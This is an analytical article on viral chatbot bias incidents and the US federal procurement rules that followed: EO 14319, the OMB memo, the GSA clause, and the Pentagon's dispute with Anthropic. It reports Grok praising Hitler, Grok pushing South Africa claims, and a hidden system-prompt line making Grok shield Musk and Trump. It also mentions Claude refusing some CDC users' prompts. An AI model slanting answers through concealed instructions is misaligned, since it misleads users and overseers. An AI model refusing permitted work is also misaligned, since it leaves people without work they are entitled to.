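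The best evidence in xAI's favor is that, by all reports at the time, the private version of Grok had not behaved like the public bot, as Mowshowitz noted. If both used the same model, the public bot's configuration must have triggered the posts. But another company's model might not have praised Hitler under the same configuration.

### The four questions applied to five incidents

| Incident | Was the stated fault the cause? | Who wrote the instruction, and why? | Same effect on another model? | Should testing or review have caught it? |
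|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's pictures | Almost certainly for the historical errors, less clearly for the refusals | Google, to vary the people shown | Yes, broadly | Yes, by asking for a pope |
| Alexa on Harris | Probably | Amazon wrote rules for Trump and Biden but apparently not for Harris | Untested, but likely for a model that argues on request | Yes, by asking about the new candidate |
| Grok, February | Yes | An xAI employee, to exclude criticism of Musk and Trump | Probably, if the model searches and follows instructions | Yes, by having a colleague read it |
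| Grok, May | Very probably | Unknown, to get a set response about South Africa | Probably | Yes, with a few ordinary posts |
| Grok, July | Probably in part | xAI staff, to make Grok blunt and engaging | Unknown | Yes, with hostile threads |

The excuse works best for Alexa. If Amazon's account is right, the answer came from a missing rule and not from an intent to help Harris. Amazon can still be accused of carelessness, since Harris had been a candidate for six weeks. A smaller open question is whether the model would have praised Trump as warmly without the rule about him.

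The system prompt explanation largely rebuts the claim that Gemini's image model had itself learned to distort history, and there is no good evidence that Google wanted historical errors. But Google did intend pictures of people to be diverse by default, and it either didn't look for the obvious errors or accepted them. The explanation also doesn't account for Gemini's refusals to draw white people.

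xAI's explanation of the July posts removes the claim that it wanted Grok to praise Hitler, which was never very likely. It also weakens the claim that Grok had a lasting far-right outlook. It leaves Musk's stated wish for a less cautious chatbot, and a serious failure of care by a company that had promised better checks two months earlier. It doesn't clear the model either, because nobody outside xAI knows whether a different one would have behaved the same way.

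The system prompt explanation for the May incident rebuts the claim that the model had developed a fixation on South Africa. But someone still wrote the instruction, presumably wanting Grok to push a particular view, though not in replies to unrelated posts such as kitten videos. By calling the change unauthorised, xAI shifted the blame from the company to an unnamed person. That may be fair when it comes to intent, but xAI decided who could edit the prompt and how easily they could avoid review.

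Blaming the system prompt is weakest as a defence of xAI in the February incident. It again clears the model, which had been citing sources that criticised its owner until someone instructed it not to. If Babuschkin's account is true, Musk did not give the order. But the instruction worked as its author intended, and xAI let one employee change Grok's political answers without asking anyone.

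## How viral incidents entered US government policy

American officials started acting on viral incidents before anyone outside the companies knew what had caused them. In early March 2024, soon after Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded documents about Gemini from Google's parent company, including records of any contacts with the Biden administration. His evidence was the pictures and Google's admission that they were wrong. A year later he asked 16 technology companies, but not xAI, whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI. No public evidence so far seems to show that an official asked Google for the pictures.

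The same committee learned more about the Alexa incident, because Amazon explained the missing rule for Harris when it briefed committee staff. A committee that can subpoena internal records may find good evidence even when it starts from a weak inference.

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which a conservative website asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. By Bailey's count, three put Donald Trump last and one refused to answer. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot, Copilot, was the one that refused. Bailey argued that a company may be deceiving consumers if it advertises a neutral chatbot but supplies a biased one, and he demanded internal records.

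Bailey's evidence was much weaker than Gemini's pictures. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, the question pushed the chatbots to give one, and Bailey cited only one answer from each. He sent his letters the week Grok praised Hitler, but didn't send one to xAI. Bailey left office that September for a job at the FBI, and the letters don't seem to have led to a lawsuit.

### The three examples in Executive Order 14319

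On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which limits the language models that federal agencies may buy. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives three examples of the problem without naming a product:

1. A "major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings.
2. "Another AI model" refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races.
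3. In "yet another case", a model said a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

All three examples match Gemini in February 2024, though a reader would naturally assume they described three different products. The first lists Gemini's best-known pictures, the second matches its refusals to draw white people, and the third is the question about Caitlyn Jenner.

The White House's examples may not all refer to Gemini. Meta's image generator also drew Black popes, and Grok gave nearly the same answer about Jenner as Gemini did. If the White House had those products in mind, its examples would be better evidence of a problem across the industry. But Gemini's versions were far more famous, and the simplest reading is that all three examples came from Gemini in one month.

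They were also 17 months old by then, and in that spring's public ratings Google's models had seemed the least slanted of any company's. The order doesn't mention the audits that found a leftward lean in most chatbots, though these were better evidence for the White House's general concern than any of the three anecdotes.

The order also attributes the altered historical figures to a model "trained to prioritize DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] requirements at the cost of accuracy". Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and hadn't allowed for requests where a range was obviously wrong. In both accounts the diversity was deliberate, but they differ on whether Google knowingly gave up accuracy to get it. Solana's sources, who said the team knew about the errors before launch, support the White House on this point. If those sources are right, "trained" is also partly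 accurate, though it applies to the small model that rewrote users' requests and not to the image generator.

The order came 15 days after Grok praised Hitler on 8 July, but it doesn't mention the incident. Staff may have written most of the text before then. The order also names only one ideology, DEI, which it calls "one of the most pervasive and destructive". The omission shows which incidents the White House was thinking about, but the rules apply to any language model, including Grok.

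### The "intentionally encode" test

Agencies may buy only models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It applies whether or not errors are intentional. Every chatbot makes mistakes, so all of them would fail under a strict reading, but the order tells officials to allow for technical limitations.

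The second principle, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asked for those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A company can therefore comply by publishing its system prompt, specifications or test results.

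None of the earlier incidents involved a contract under this order, but applying the test to them shows what it would catch:

| Incident | Deliberate political instruction or tuning? | Could users see it? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's poems, 2023 | No good evidence of any | Not applicable | No breach |
| Gemini's pictures, 2024 | Yes, to vary the people shown | No | Breach, if the rule covers image tools |
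| Alexa on Harris, 2024 | No, if Amazon's account is right | Not applicable | No breach |
| Grok, February 2025 | Yes, to protect Musk and Trump | Not until users extracted it | Breach |
| Grok, May 2025 | Very probably | No | Breach |
| Grok, July 2025: public instruction | Yes | Yes, on GitHub | Probably no breach |
| Grok, July 2025: old instructions | Written deliberately, restored by accident | No | Unclear |

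Gemini's pictures count as ideological here because the order's definition of DEI includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

The test sensibly distinguishes Amazon's oversight from the hidden line that shielded Musk and Trump, and it requires evidence about developers, which a screenshot can't provide. But the praise of Hitler, the worst output, might not breach the rule against encoding, since nobody seems to have intended it. Much of the leftward lean measured in audits could also be allowed if it came from training documents or raters rather than a decision. An agency could still object that such a model isn't a "neutral" tool, but that dispute would again be about outputs.

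The exception also lets a company give its chatbot almost any slant, as long as it discloses the slant. The rule is reasonable for a buyer, who can read the disclosure and choose another vendor, but it is less useful to a member of the public who uses an agency's chatbot and never sees the disclosure.

### What the budget office asked for

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency purchasing. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them on 11 December 2025 in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI".

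Agencies must ask every seller of a language model for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a document summarising how the developer trained and tested the model
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Most large developers already had all four required items. If the planned use seems to justify it, an agency may also request more revealing material, including system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. It may also ask about changes made to satisfy a foreign government, which would cover DeepSeek's refusals.

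So the evidence that would have settled most arguments about these incidents is in the optional part. Paired prompts were the right test for the Trump poem, and a copy of the system prompt would have revealed the February instruction to Grok if the agency had looked during the few days the instruction was in place.

Under M-26-04, contracts should allow an agency to terminate when a vendor "refuses to take corrective action" on an identified fault. The executive order makes the vendor pay the costs of removing the model. One embarrassing answer would start a complaint but would not by itself end the contract.

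The requirements have large exceptions. They don't apply to models acquired under a free, open-source licence or to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow them for the latter. For image generators, agencies need only use the memo as a guide "where practicable". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out that this is odd, since the order's first example was about images. It also notes that the memo doesn't ban any particular model.

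Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), dated 8 May, gives the department's contracting officers instructions for applying the memo.

Critics outside the industry thought OMB had asked for too little. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that complaints about bad outputs may reach only the vendor. OMB also requires agencies to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the big developers already had contracts. Hickok recommends independent tests and public reporting. Companies' own tests can be informative, but an agency that relies on them cannot check them.

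### How the GSA clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was in some ways stricter than the order. It named DEI again, and it banned encoding partisan or ideological judgments, even disclosed ones. A company that published a slanted system prompt could therefore have complied with the order and still broken the contract. But the draft required contractors to make only "commercial efforts" to comply.

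GSA revised the draft in June. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, contractors would have to "ensure" compliance, so trying to comply would not be enough. The new draft dropped the reference to DEI and listed ways a slant might be introduced, including training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and retrieved documents. That list fits the history of these incidents much better than the order's word "trained" does.

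GSA had received more than 75 comments on the rule by August. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule and called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. A coalition of government contractors said its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Nvidia worried instead that the rule would put duties on publishers of open models who have no dealings with the government and never see its data.

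GSA published the final clause at the end of September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on encoding ideological judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

| Text | Names DEI as a dogma? | Bans encoding partisan or ideological judgments? | What the seller must do |
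|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, unless users asked for them or can see them | Supply a model that meets the principles |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | No | Yes, with the same exception | Provide documents and correct identified faults |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | Yes, with no exception for disclosure | Make "commercial efforts" |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | No | Yes | "Ensure" compliance |
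| Final GSA clause | No | No | Make "reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |

The government can still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. Will (2026) points out in *‘Hallelujah’* that contractors must still provide documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though the clause no longer lists those principles.

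The clause became mandatory on 19 October 2026. It covers products in which a language model is a material feature, but not tools that contractors use only internally, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations, so a formal rulemaking still has to follow.

One provision requires contractors to report, within seven days, any material change that significantly increases bias or makes outputs less truthful. This might have helped with a slow drift in a model's answers, but it would have done little about Grok's faults of May and July 2025, each of which ended within a day.

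The Pentagon followed with its own memo on 20 October. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the memo makes compliance with the White House directives mandatory and provides three templates, one each for choosing which documents to request, asking vendors for them and writing the contract. Officials may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The memo adds no new definition of bias, so it doesn't clarify what counts as ideological beyond what the order says.

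### Grok's federal contracts

Democrats and advocacy groups have used Grok's posts much as the White House used Gemini's pictures. In July 2025, within a week of the MechaHitler posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. That September, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited the posts in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth questioning the award.

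In the same month, xAI agreed to provide Grok to federal agencies for 18 months at $0.42 per agency. A coalition of civil society groups told OMB that buying or using Grok violated Trump's order. According to Hickok, whose organisation is a member, the coalition's examples include Grok outputs that claimed white genocide and questioned the Holocaust death toll. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". By March 2026 the administration had taken no such action, and Grok was available on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform open to more than 3 million people.

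The coalition's examples have the same weakness as those in the order. They are old outputs from a public product, and xAI had removed at least some of the instructions behind them. They don't show how the version sold to the government behaves. They also don't prove that Grok leans right, since Americans rated its answers as left-leaning in 2025.

The coalition's better argument is that xAI, by its own account, lost control of Grok's instructions three times in five months. A buyer may reasonably care about that whatever Grok's politics are, even if each fault was brief. Hickok also cites xAI's model cards. In the Grok 4 card, xAI acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about what it had done to reduce it, and the Grok 4.1 card doesn't contain the word "bias". Under M-26-04, an agency could ask xAI for the missing information, but the public can't tell whether any has.

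### The "woke" charge against Anthropic

In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. A dispute over what the military could do with Claude prompted this, not a screenshot.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic in late 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't directly see how the department was using the model.

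Hegseth had already linked such limits to political bias. One paragraph of a January strategy memo from the Department of War (2026) bans models with ideological "tuning" that makes them less truthful, and also requires models "free from usage policy constraints" on lawful military applications. The first requirement concerns what a model says and the second concerns how its owner allows it to be used, so a model could meet either one without meeting the other.

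At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He did not complain that Claude was unsafe or insecure, and he praised its "exquisite capabilities". Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. Trump's post came the next afternoon, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems.

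Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that there were two designations under different laws, and the courts have split so far. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its distrust of the company, which was partly due to Anthropic's criticism in the press. The court found this to be unlawful retaliation for speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

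A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for Anthropic's views on regulating AI. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once kept it from doing what government users asked. One such case was probably at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, where the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts. The California court had found no evidence in the record that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

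CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the definition of a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably grant one. The second designation remains in effect in the meantime.

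Neither ruling addresses whether Claude leans left. Audits find that it does, to a degree that depends on the test, but the government didn't rely on them. Refusing to support autonomous weapons isn't evidence of what a chatbot will say about taxes or abortion.

### Buying a product and policing speech

The government's best argument is that it is a customer. Under the order, the government "should be hesitant to regulate" AI in the private market, but it doesn't have to buy a model it considers unreliable. An agency's chatbot also speaks for the agency, and citizens of any party could object if it lectured them. Even the California court accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

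Free-speech objections become stronger when the government's buying decisions affect more than its own purchases. Crowell & Moring describe the US government as the world's largest buyer of goods and services, whose terms can influence how companies design products for everyone. If a developer finds it cheaper to train one model than two, a rule for models sold to agencies may also change what ordinary users read. The measures against Anthropic went much further, because Hegseth also told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Telling other customers to stop buying goes beyond choosing a product and punishes the seller.

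Vague terms add to the problem. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people", and worried that officials could apply the label to whatever they disliked. The law firm Baker Botts warned that under the March draft, a company's tests for demographic bias might count as ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor", but much less than the earlier drafts did.

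A company could also pass one agency's test and fail another's, because chatbots' answers vary by chance and respectable audits rank the same models very differently. Neither the March draft nor the reported wording of the final clause sets a pass mark. If a model gave an objectionable answer once in 1,000 tries, a test of 3,000 questions would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A rule that tolerated no such answers would fail almost any model, and officials could choose which failures to act on. The March draft also allowed the government to keep its test questions secret. Secrecy stops companies from training a model to pass, but it makes it hard to challenge a failing result given for political reasons. GSA's June draft offered a reasonable compromise, under which the government would have to reveal its methods if it penalised a company for bias.

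These objections seem decisive against demanding guaranteed neutrality, but the final clause no longer demands it. They are less convincing against testing itself. An agency could publish its scoring rules, run paired prompts many times and set a maximum difference between the two sides' scores, while keeping some of the questions private.

Even "unsolicited ideological content" has a workable meaning if officials focus on the word "unsolicited". A tester could ask a model several thousand ordinary questions about benefits, passports or baseball and count how often it brought up politics unasked, a test Grok would have failed in May 2025.
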